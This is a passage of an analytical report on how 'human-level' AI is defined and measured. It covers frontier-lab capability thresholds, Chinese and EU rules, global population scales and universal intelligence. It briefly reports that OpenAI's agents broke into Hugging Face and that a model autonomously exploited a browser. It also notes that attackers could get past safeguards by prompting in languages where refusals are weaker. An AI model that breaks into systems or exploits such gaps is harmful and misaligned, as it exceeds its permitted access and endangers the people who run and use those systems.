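HLMI also requires machines to work more cheaply than people, so the date it arrives depends on wages. Suppose that a laundry-folding robot costs $8 an hour to run, and that the cost halves every three years. The robot is already cheaper than a worker who earns $16 an hour, but it would take nine years to match one who earns $1. If "human workers" includes the lowest-paid people in the world, a rich country could automate its laundries about nine years before the robot met the definition.

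## Capability thresholds in company policies and law

Researchers can disagree for years, without much harm, about when AI will reach human level, but people who apply a safety policy or a law have to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, often within weeks of its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their thresholds by particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, rather than by "AGI". Many of these definitions still involve a comparison with people.

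### The people in company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger. It requires strong safeguards before release for models at the High level, and already during development for models at the Critical level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

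| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | People with, for example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree | People with low to medium resources |
| New weapons | An expert | A well-funded team that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | No separate level |
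| AI research | OpenAI's researchers, as if each had a mid-career engineer as an assistant | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | Any team of Google researchers working on AI |

The people in the top two rows are possible attackers, and evaluators have to judge how much a model would help them. This depends partly on their training, since a biology degree can include a great deal of laboratory work or very little. Suppose a task requires 10 points of skill and a model adds 4 points to whoever uses it. Graduates with 7 points could then do the task and graduates with 3 could not, so evaluators who recruited in two countries might reach opposite verdicts. But anyone with an internet connection might get access to the model, so the safeguards should be strong enough for the better-trained graduates, wherever they live.

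Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on salaries as well as skill. Models can meet it by replacing the whole research staff at no more than five times the cost. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, a system that does the same work for $3 million qualifies. At a laboratory in Bengaluru where researchers cost $100,000, the limit would be $500,000, so the same system would not qualify. Using Anthropic's own salaries is still reasonable, because the company wants to know when its own research might speed up.

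### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model separately for each danger, placing it at the Critical level for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The level involves no comparison with people, and culture hardly affects it because a browser exploit works the same way in every country. Whether a model has reached it does depend partly on judgement about which systems count as well protected. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. The security company Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

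Companies differ more over AI that speeds up AI research. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold, which AI can meet by doubling the pace of progress. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the filing concerns the progress Anthropic expects and the card concerns a single model.

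OpenAI might have reached a different verdict on the same evidence. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. A company that had only doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but could be far below OpenAI's. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

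Anthropic measures the doubling against its own past rate of progress, so a slower company could cross the same threshold with less progress. In Anthropic's example, a company that normally makes its training 9 times as effective each year would need a factor of 81 (9²) to double its pace. A company whose usual factor is 4 would need only 16, which is about 1.26 times the faster company's usual pace (log 16 / log 9).

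Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to its thresholds for AI research and new weapons since the previous report. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also promised to revise its framework, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and early tests raised concerns about Astra's hacking ability.

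### Frameworks in China

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. Evaluators consider what a model can do, where it will be used, and who might misuse it, so two equally capable models could end up in different zones.

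The framework covers largely the same dangers as the American companies' lists, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and uncontrolled AI research. When the laboratory first applied it, it found no model beyond a red line, but it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. OpenAI made a similar judgement in the same month, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without firm evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. The Shanghai researchers also used biology tests from American research groups, which may explain some of the agreement, but it is hard to find a specifically Chinese idea of dangerous ability in the results.

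Chinese rules on content are much more distinctive. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, which later became a national standard, providers of generative AI need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable, and violating "core socialist values" is one of the faults that make an answer unacceptable. A model that described the 1989 Tiananmen protests frankly could be unacceptable in China and unremarkable in France. The test reflects a real difference in values, but it measures what a model says rather than whether it is as capable as a person.

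### When a poor baseline exaggerates danger

OpenAI's High level for biological weapons concerns novices, but most of its tests compare the model with experts. OpenAI reasons that a model that can solve practical laboratory problems might pass this skill on to a novice. For three of the four tests, OpenAI set the pass mark at about the 80th percentile of a group of experts. The fourth uses the experts' most common answer to each question.

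| Test | Experts | Pass mark | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Hands-on knowledge | Not stated | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

If the experts were tired or rushed, the pass mark would be too low and the model would look more dangerous than it is, an error that *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of. Exceptionally good experts would make the pass mark too high and the model would look safer than it is. A company therefore has a motive to compare its model with weak experts when it wants to look impressive in an advertisement and with strong ones when it wants to avoid costly safeguards.

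The groups are also small. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score. If the 12 were a random sample of their profession, the person with that score could rank anywhere from the 52nd to the 95th percentile of the whole profession (a 95% range). Astra's margin on unpublished procedures is probably large enough that this uncertainty wouldn't change the result. The result for published procedures is less certain, because a somewhat weaker group of 19 could have put the pass mark below Astra's score.

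Studies that measure how much a model helps novices can go wrong in a different way, by recruiting participants who are much too weak or much too strong. Either mistake would make the model look less helpful, and so less dangerous. Suppose that 10% of suitable novices complete a task without the model and 50% complete it with the model, a gain of 40 percentage points. Among people who know almost nothing, the figures might be 0% and 5%, a gain of only 5 points, because they can't follow the model's advice. Among people who are nearly experts, the figures might be 85% and 95%, a gain of only 10 points.

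Overstating the danger and understating it are not equally costly. If an unnecessary safeguard costs C and a missed danger costs L, a company that minimises its expected losses should treat the threshold as crossed when the probability of danger exceeds

C / (C + L)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability of danger reaches 1%. OpenAI applies similar logic when it counts refusals as correct answers and treats Astra as High even though Astra passed only three of the four tests. An evaluator this cautious doesn't need a perfectly representative group of experts.

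Readers still need to know who the experts were. For full credit under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer must disclose anything about how it recruited experts that is likely to bias the sample. The standard's model answer notes that 13 of 15 experts were based in the United States. The standard also requires developers to report how much time the experts had and what they could look up. OpenAI gives the number and qualifications of the 12 experts in the table but omits both of these details.

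Legal restrictions can also produce national samples. In another model answer, a developer explains that it has no human baseline because US export controls would limit the test to "US persons", a restriction the company couldn't avoid by choosing to recruit more widely. Instead of a human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows thresholds set by a panel of specialists or a comparison with other models. Comparing models is risky because each new model may look acceptable next to a predecessor that was already dangerous.

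### One company under two laws

Companies' thresholds are starting to become legally binding. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law now requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework.

OpenAI covers these legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026). It uses the same novices and experts as the older *Preparedness Framework* but sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. The newer threshold is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the older one is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The obvious reason for the difference is that California's law uses the lower figures.

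The law also uses a human comparison to define loss of control, which includes a model acting autonomously in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Legal systems define these crimes differently, but the differences would rarely matter if a model had killed someone.

Official terms for AI are diverging too. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. An official in Brazil could easily think an American document about ordinary software was about those systems.

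### Counting operations

The main alternative in law is to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law covers models above 10²⁶ and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The thresholds differ, but officials in both places can agree on how many operations a model's training took.

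For most language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Like OpenAI's recent proposal to limit AI by how well a model predicts text, this measure requires no human baseline, and no one has to translate an examination.

The number of operations used to train a model is a weak guide to its ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. Export controls had given Chinese developers a strong reason to use fewer chips, so the same threshold may affect companies differently depending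 on their country.

Training methods also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ about 27 months later. A fixed computing threshold therefore comes to exempt models as capable as those it once covered.

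The EU treats its compute threshold only as a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can designate models below it, and developers can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. The underlying legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. European law therefore compares models with other AI models, and the standard rises whenever those models improve.

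### The AGI clause

The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI is the clearest case of money and rights depending on a comparison with humans. Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI. That month, the decision passed to an independent panel. Until the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft's cloud service would remain the only one to offer outside developers direct access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

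OpenAI would have benefited from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. If the panel had relied on the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work", the companies' lawyers could have argued about whose work to count and which year's prices to use. They would have had good reason to, even though both companies are American and their executives probably picture much the same office worker. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that incentives can lead people to adopt goals that lack scientific or social merit, and a contract like this one gives each side an incentive to favour a particular definition.

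The companies never had to agree on what human-level AI is, because in April 2026 they removed the question from the contract.

### Testing in ten languages

National AI safety institutes have examined whether a test produces the same result in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore's institute, with partners including Japan, Kenya, South Korea, France and the United Kingdom. The participants tested two open models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

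The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, although the pattern varied with the type of harm. The institutes used both human reviewers and an AI model to judge the answers, and the two agreed more in some languages than in others. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to local circumstances and that human reviewers need clearer instructions.

These tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, so they don't show that a model is more capable in one language than another. They still matter for thresholds, because a company's judgement of the remaining risk depends on its safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English and 90% in Telugu. An attacker who asked in Telugu, using translation software if necessary, would succeed ten times as often as one who asked in English. A company that tested only in English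 would therefore underestimate the danger, including the danger to English speakers.

### Culture and simpler causes

Causes other than culture explain most of the inconsistencies between thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the same city, yet their thresholds require very different accelerations of AI research, while the framework from the Chinese laboratory in Shanghai covers much the same dangers as theirs. Astra's three verdicts differ because they concern different risks, and OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm differ because they serve different legal duties. The dispute built into the AGI clause comes from the parties' opposing interests.

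However, the similarity between the frameworks is only weak evidence that a group starting from scratch in Nairobi or Dhaka would choose the same thresholds. The Shanghai framework came out after the first American ones, and the people who wrote it already knew the field's ideas.

Such a group might object to the dollar figures. An AI-assisted attack that destroyed a year of Kenya's economic output, roughly $130 billion, would fall short of the "hundreds of billions" in the *Preparedness Framework* unless it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people. In the United States, damage equal to just 1% of annual output, about $300 billion, would qualify. California's lower figure of $1 billion reduces this problem for large countries, but it still exceeds the annual output of several island states.

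Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and incident reports. Common measurements would help regulators agree on what a model can do, but governments would still have to decide how much damage is too much. For Kenya, a threshold set as a share of national output would be very different from one set in dollars.

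## Scales based on the whole world's population

People who object to comparing AI systems with San Franciscans, bar candidates or Google's own researchers could compare them with everyone in the world instead. Romero and colleagues propose scales on which each level corresponds to the share of the world's population that could solve a problem. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so the researchers start with people who took existing tests and use language models to estimate how everyone else would do.

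### How ADeLe rates a question

The scales come from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a system that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built to explain and predict which questions an AI system will get right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes the system, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*).

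ADeLe rates a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer. For example, in one children's puzzle, someone moves a marble while Sally is away, and the child has to say where she will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

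A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided that none of the question's other demands is higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding hundreds of hard questions to the test would lower the model's average score but leave the 4.3 unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues based the spacing of the levels on schooling. For the knowledge scales, they matched levels 1 to 5 to primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From statistics such as the OECD's on how many people reach each stage, they concluded that roughly one person in 10^(L−1) could answer a question at level L. They then used the same tenfold spacing as a rule of thumb for every other scale. School attendance gives no reason to expect this spacing for attention or spatial reasoning, and the OECD's figures mostly describe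 rich countries.

GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions in the collection. As a check, five team members rated 900 of the questions, with three people rating each one. They agreed well on most scales and least on social science and applied science. Zhou and colleagues list cultural differences among the causes of disagreement, along with words misread by raters who don't use English daily.

### One question, step by step

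Romero and colleagues keep these ratings but try to replace the rule of thumb with data. Their human results come from PISA, TIMSS, ICAR (a free set of reasoning puzzles), UK Biobank (a health study that tested Britons aged 40 to 69), and ReliabilityBench (which tested 189 people in Britain and the United States). A PISA question about walking can illustrate the method's five steps.

1. Researchers take a question with a known success rate. A man's steps per minute, n, and the length of his pace in metres, P, follow the formula n/P = 140. Bernard's pace is 0.80 metres, and pupils have to find his speed. He takes 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of PISA pupils got this right.
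2. A language model rates the question on the 18 scales. Suppose its highest rating is for quantitative reasoning. The question then helps to calibrate that scale and no other.
3. A language model reads the question, a description of the pupils and their success rate. It estimates how likely a random person anywhere in the world would be to succeed, allowing for age, health, schooling and forgetting. The paper prints no estimate for Bernard's question, so suppose it is 8%.
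4. A formula turns the estimate p into a level, L = −log_B(p). With a base B of 10, the level is 1.1.
5. After many questions, researchers fit a line between the levels from the ratings and the levels from the estimates. Its slope gives each scale a base of its own.

The paper also uses a second formula, L = log_B(√B / p), which gives Bernard's question a level of 1.6. With a base of 10, the two formulas are always half a level apart, and the school rule from Zhou and colleagues is another half a level higher. Half a level changes the number of people by a factor of about 3.2, so the choice among them greatly affects what Llama's 4.3 means.

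| Definition of a level | People who could answer a question at level 4.3 |
|---|---|
| School rule | 1 in 2,000 |
| Formula with √B, base 10 | 1 in 6,300 |
| Formula without √B, base 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Formula without √B, recalibrated base for knowledge (about 5) | 1 in 1,100 |

The recalibrated bases range from 32 for the length of a task to 1.3 for spatial reasoning. A base of 1.3 means that going up a level reduces the success rate by only about a fifth, so the levels hardly separate easy questions from hard ones. On the scale for understanding other minds, questions with higher ratings turned out to be easier, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having too few examples. They conclude that several scales need harder questions at the top. The bases are also accurate only if the estimates for the world's population are accurate.

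### How good the estimates are

Survey statisticians routinely correct for unrepresentative samples. They divide the population into groups, measure the success rate p_g in each group, and weight it by the group's share of the population, w_g:

p = Σ w_g p_g

The PISA sample represents about 20 million pupils, or roughly 0.25% of the world's population. A language model has to estimate the success rates of the other 99.75% from text about them in its training data.

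There is no true figure for the whole world to check the result against, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave five language models the results from one part of a sample, such as men or a single country, and had them predict the results for the whole sample. For each test, the table compares the model with the smallest error to the simplest alternative, assuming that the whole sample does exactly as well as the part.

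| | Average error | Correlation with the true results |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR, no adjustment | 6.8 points | 0.95 |
| ICAR, GPT-5 | 3.0 points | 0.98 |
| TIMSS, no adjustment | 12.9 points | 0.83 |
| TIMSS, DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 points | 0.71 |

The ICAR result is a success, but the task was fairly easy because each subgroup the model predicted from was part of the sample it had to predict. If 60% of women and 70% of men solve a puzzle, and women are 66% of the sample, the overall rate is 63.4%, only 3.4 points from the women's rate. In the original ICAR study, most participants were students and about three-quarters lived in the United States. Predicting all participants' results from the men's requires much less extrapolation than predicting the results of farmers in Malawi.

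TIMSS is closer to the real problem because the groups it compares are countries. On TIMSS, the best of the five models barely improved on making no adjustment, and three did worse. The drop in correlation may be overstated, since the paper averages the unadjusted correlations country by country but seems to pool the models' predictions. Even so, the results give little reason to trust the method across countries.

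Romero and colleagues sorted the countries into two clusters by how well the predictions worked. In a mainly Western cluster that includes the United States, England and Australia, predictions had a correlation of about 0.59 with the true results. In the other, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the predictions contained almost no information about which questions were harder. The researchers attribute this to cultural distance and argue that the method fails predictably instead of at random. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because sorting countries by performance will always produce a better cluster and a worse one, and Finland is usually considered a Western country. Whatever the explanation, a scale for the whole world needs estimates that work in Indonesia and Egypt, which have about 400 million people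 between them.

The paper also reports "errors" for the world estimates. These seem to be the distance between each estimate and the success rate of the people who actually took the test, in which case a model that made no adjustment would get a perfect score. The figures are more useful as evidence of how much the models' estimates differ. On TIMSS, DeepSeek's world estimates differed from the pupils' results by 9 points on average, and the other four models' by 43 to 45 points. If 60% of pupils answer a question correctly, downward adjustments of 9 and 44 points give world rates of 51% and 16%. These rates are only half a level apart on the logarithmic scale, but only the first means that most people in the world can answer the question.

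### Whether the choice of population is like the choice of the metre

Romero and colleagues accept that their reference population is a convention and compare it with the metre. French scientists in the 1790s defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. They got the distance slightly wrong, so the metre is about 0.2 millimetres shorter than they intended, but this has never mattered. Similarly, once human data have fixed the scales, researchers can place any group of people or any AI system on them. PISA pupils might be above the world average in metacognition and below it in everyday knowledge.

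This works if changing the population only changes the unit. Suppose 10%, 1% and 0.1% of one population can solve questions A, B and C respectively, and 20%, 4% and 0.8% of another can. By the simpler formula, the levels are 1, 2 and 3 in the first population and 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 in the second. Multiplying by 0.7 converts the first set into the second, just as multiplying by 3.3 converts metres into feet.

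Real groups can differ in ways that no conversion can fix, as arithmetic tests of Indian market children and schoolchildren show. The market children's success rates were 45% on abstract sums with paper and 36% on a shopping problem without it, which put the tasks at levels 0.35 and 0.44, or about equally hard. The schoolchildren's rates were 59% and 1%, which put the same tasks at 0.23 and 2.0. Converting the market children's levels into the schoolchildren's would mean multiplying the first by about 0.7 and the second by 4.5, whereas every length in metres converts to feet by the same factor.

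Those two groups were an extreme case. Among the 87 countries in the TIMSS comparison, the average rank correlation between a country's results and the whole sample's was 0.79. If difficulty roughly follows a bell curve, about one pair of questions in five is in the opposite order in a typical country compared with the whole sample. The metre analogy is therefore a fair approximation for school mathematics and science among pupils who are used to tests. There is much less reason to rely on it for everyday knowledge, or for people who never went to school.

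Romero and colleagues caution that large countries such as India and China can dominate a world average. Suppose that 90% of the people in a country know a local custom, and 1% of everyone else does. If the country is India, with about 18% of the world's people, the world rate is about 17% and a question about the custom is at level 0.8. If it is Finland, the rate is about 1.1% and the level is 2.0. Knowing the Finnish custom would count as a much rarer ability than knowing the Indian one, although each is common knowledge in its own country.

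The other caveat is that the world's population includes infants and people with dementia, which makes "human level" easier for AI to reach. This effect is small on a logarithmic scale. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and even if none of them could answer a question, including them would raise the question's level by only 0.12. The effect matters more when comparing AI with the median person. If everyone under 15 scored below everyone else, the median of the whole population would be at the 33rd percentile of those aged 15 and over. Burnell and colleagues propose a baseline of adults with upper secondary education, which would set a considerably higher standard.

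### The OECD's five levels

The OECD, which runs PISA, took a different approach with its AI Capability Indicators, released in a trial version in June 2025. The indicators are nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for AGI. One of the scales covers robots and another covers handling objects, so a system without a body could not qualify.

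The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI as of November 2024 at level 3 in language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates AI at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, metacognition, manipulation and robotic intelligence.

The OECD's levels show how hard a task has been for AI, which can be very different from how hard it is for people. A robot at level 2 for manipulation can pick up moderately soft objects in a fairly tidy space with no time limit, as most small children can. A system at level 2 for problem solving can tackle complex professional problems, which most adults can't. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and plans to make the comparisons more consistent.

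Few of these descriptions depend on knowing a particular country's songs or laws, so in that respect the indicators are more neutral than a test built from American examinations. But many of the abilities have no formal tests, so the scales rely on experts' judgements, which aren't always consistent. One scale expects AI to stop making things up only at level 5, while another puts the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3.

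The OECD planned the first update to its ratings for the beginning of 2026, but its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new ones in June. The published ratings predate even GPT-5, so they are of little use for judging GPT-6 Astra. In May, the OECD published a measure of how close AI is to the abilities that different occupations require. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the gaps were smallest in office and administrative support. Assessments for individual countries may follow.

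### When people disagree with the answer key

A scale based on success rates also needs correct answers, which some questions may not have. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. They had 117 people recruited through the website Prolific answer on sliders from 0 to 100. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest for simple ethical questions, at 88%. For judging whether a remark was supportive, it was 45%, slightly below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

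One of those remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The benchmark's answer was "unsupportive", but people rated the remark's supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A language model that matched the answer key perfectly would beat the benchmark's human baseline by disagreeing with most people.

Such a question would also distort a world scale. If only 19% of people chose the official answer, the formula would rate the question as hard as working out Bernard's walking speed, even though most people just read the remark differently from whoever wrote the answer key. Some of these questions have no single answer even in principle, because people in different places disagree about what is morally permissible.

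Ying and colleagues recommend recording the whole spread of people's answers instead of one official label. They want to know whether AI is human-like, meaning that its judgements, doubts and errors resemble people's. This differs from whether AI is human-level, since copying people's mistakes in mathematics, for example, would not be an achievement. Their study has only about ten responses per question, far too few to compare countries, and they note that recruiting participants online can bias a sample.

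### What a multi-country baseline would need

A baseline for the whole world's population would start with random samples of households in countries that together represent most of the world's people. School surveys can't provide this. PISA, for example, covers only 15-year-olds in at least the seventh year of school. Many of the people it misses can't read well, so interviewers would have to ask some questions aloud and use familiar objects for others. Researchers would also need to check that translated questions are equally hard for people of equal ability, as the large school surveys try to do.

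The rarer an ability is, the more people researchers must test to measure it. With 25 correct answers, they can estimate a question's level to within about 0.2. Getting that many takes a random sample of about 250 people if one person in ten can answer the question, 25,000 if one in a thousand can, and 2.5 million if one in 100,000 can. Direct testing is therefore realistic up to about level 3. For rarer skills, researchers could test specialists and estimate what share of the population they make up. If half of all heart surgeons can answer a question and almost nobody else can, the world's success rate is half the surgeons' share of the population.

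Choosing the tasks would also require data from many countries, because people with the same job title do different tasks in different economies. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) combines three surveys of workers to estimate exposure to AI in 108 countries, which have about 89% of the world's employment. For countries without a survey, it predicts exposure with a regression fitted to the survey data. Romero and colleagues also fill gaps by prediction, but they use a language model, whose estimates are harder to inspect.

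Language models could still help fill the gaps if researchers first tested them properly. In a fair test, researchers would hide all the results from one region, such as West Africa, have the model predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. This would be much closer to the real task than predicting a whole sample from part of it.

The OECD has some of the necessary experience. *From PISA to AI* describes its ambition to build "a PISA for AI", and the OECD expects to begin developing new tests in 2027. If it also collected human results, it could publish the success rate for every question in every country, along with the world average. A Kenyan ministry could then calculate the levels for its own population, and anyone could see which questions rank differently in difficulty from one population to another.

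## Measures that do not refer to people

Even a scale based on the whole world's population uses people as its unit. In 2007, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without referring to people. They condensed dozens of existing definitions into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula that applies equally to a person, a thermostat and a computer program.

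### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define the intelligence Υ of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The weight is 1/1,024 for a 10-bit program and about one in a million for a 20-bit program.

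Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated it by generating random programs in BF, a tiny programming language, and running simple learning agents in the resulting environments. As expected, the more sophisticated learners generally ranked higher.

The formula has no human baseline or examination, but its scores depend on the choice of programming language or, equivalently, of the "reference machine" that runs the programs, because program length varies with that choice. Suppose that only two environments matter, a maze and an auction. On one machine the maze takes 3 bits and the auction 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the auction, and agent B earns the reverse. A then scores 0.116 and B scores 0.041. On a machine where the auction takes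 3 bits and the maze 5, the two agents swap scores.

A standard theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by running a translator, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. This hardly matters for a program of a billion bits, but universal intelligence gives most of its weight to short programs, and a translator of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

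In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed how far the choice of machine can change the result. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, such as always pressing the same button.
2. Construct an environment that pays well while the agent follows this policy, and pays nothing ever again once it does anything else.
3. A computer can simulate this environment, so there is a reference machine on which its program is short enough to get nearly all the weight.
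4. On that machine the button-presser scores close to the maximum, while an agent that starts by exploring scores close to zero.

The result applies even to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent. AIXI gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

One could fairly reply that nobody would choose such a perverse machine, and that researchers could agree on a sensible one, much as scientists agreed on the metre. But there doesn't seem to be a mathematical reason to prefer any particular one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to average over all machines, giving less weight to those that are hard for others to imitate, and proved that no such average exists.

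### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion about AGI without using reference machines. In this framework, tasks come from a task distribution μ, which gives each task a probability. An AGI must satisfy nine conditions within a fixed budget of computing power, memory and time. The simplest is breadth:

P(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, for example, the agent must perform acceptably on at least 95% of the tasks it draws. Other conditions include learning from earlier tasks and accurately estimating its chance of success.

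The main proof uses an agent that does one task well and another badly. The agent can qualify as an AGI if every task is like the first, and fails if every task is like the second. Majumdar concludes that "this system is an AGI" is undefined, rather than false, until someone states the task distribution. Countries C and D are an example, since their different mixes of office and physical work led to opposite verdicts on one system.

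Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can destroy an agent's AGI status, but the proof covers only changes larger than δ. The size of the change needed depends on how close the agent's failure rate is to the limit. If the limit is 5% and the agent fails 4% of tasks, replacing about 1% of the tasks with ones it can't do is enough to disqualify it. If it fails only 0.1%, nearly 5% of the tasks have to be replaced.

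Majumdar calls "human-level" a sociological comparison with no fixed meaning, because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools. A definition that does not refer to people still requires someone to choose the task distribution, just as universal intelligence requires someone to choose the reference machine.

The choice of weights doesn't matter if one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, because it then scores higher under any weights that count those tasks. A judgment about a single system can also hold under many different weights. For example, a system that could do 90% of office work and 80% of physical work could do most of the work in any country. Majumdar allows for this by letting a claim cover a stated class of distributions instead of a single one.

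Such agreement is possible for human tasks, but not for all computable environments. Leike and Hutter also proved that if two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes the other, so neither can be better in every environment. Leaving people out therefore makes it harder to agree on a ranking, because human life rules out environments that reward pressing one button forever.

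### Core knowledge

When François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, he kept people as the reference point but tried to use only what all people share. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had.

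A fair comparison of learners then needs a common starting point. Chollet took his from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that humans have a few systems of "core knowledge" from infancy. His list has four parts:

- objects, which persist and move as wholes
- agents, which pursue goals
- numbers and simple counting
- basic geometry, such as symmetry and whether one thing is inside another

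In the original puzzles, a test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs with games but relies on the same core knowledge.

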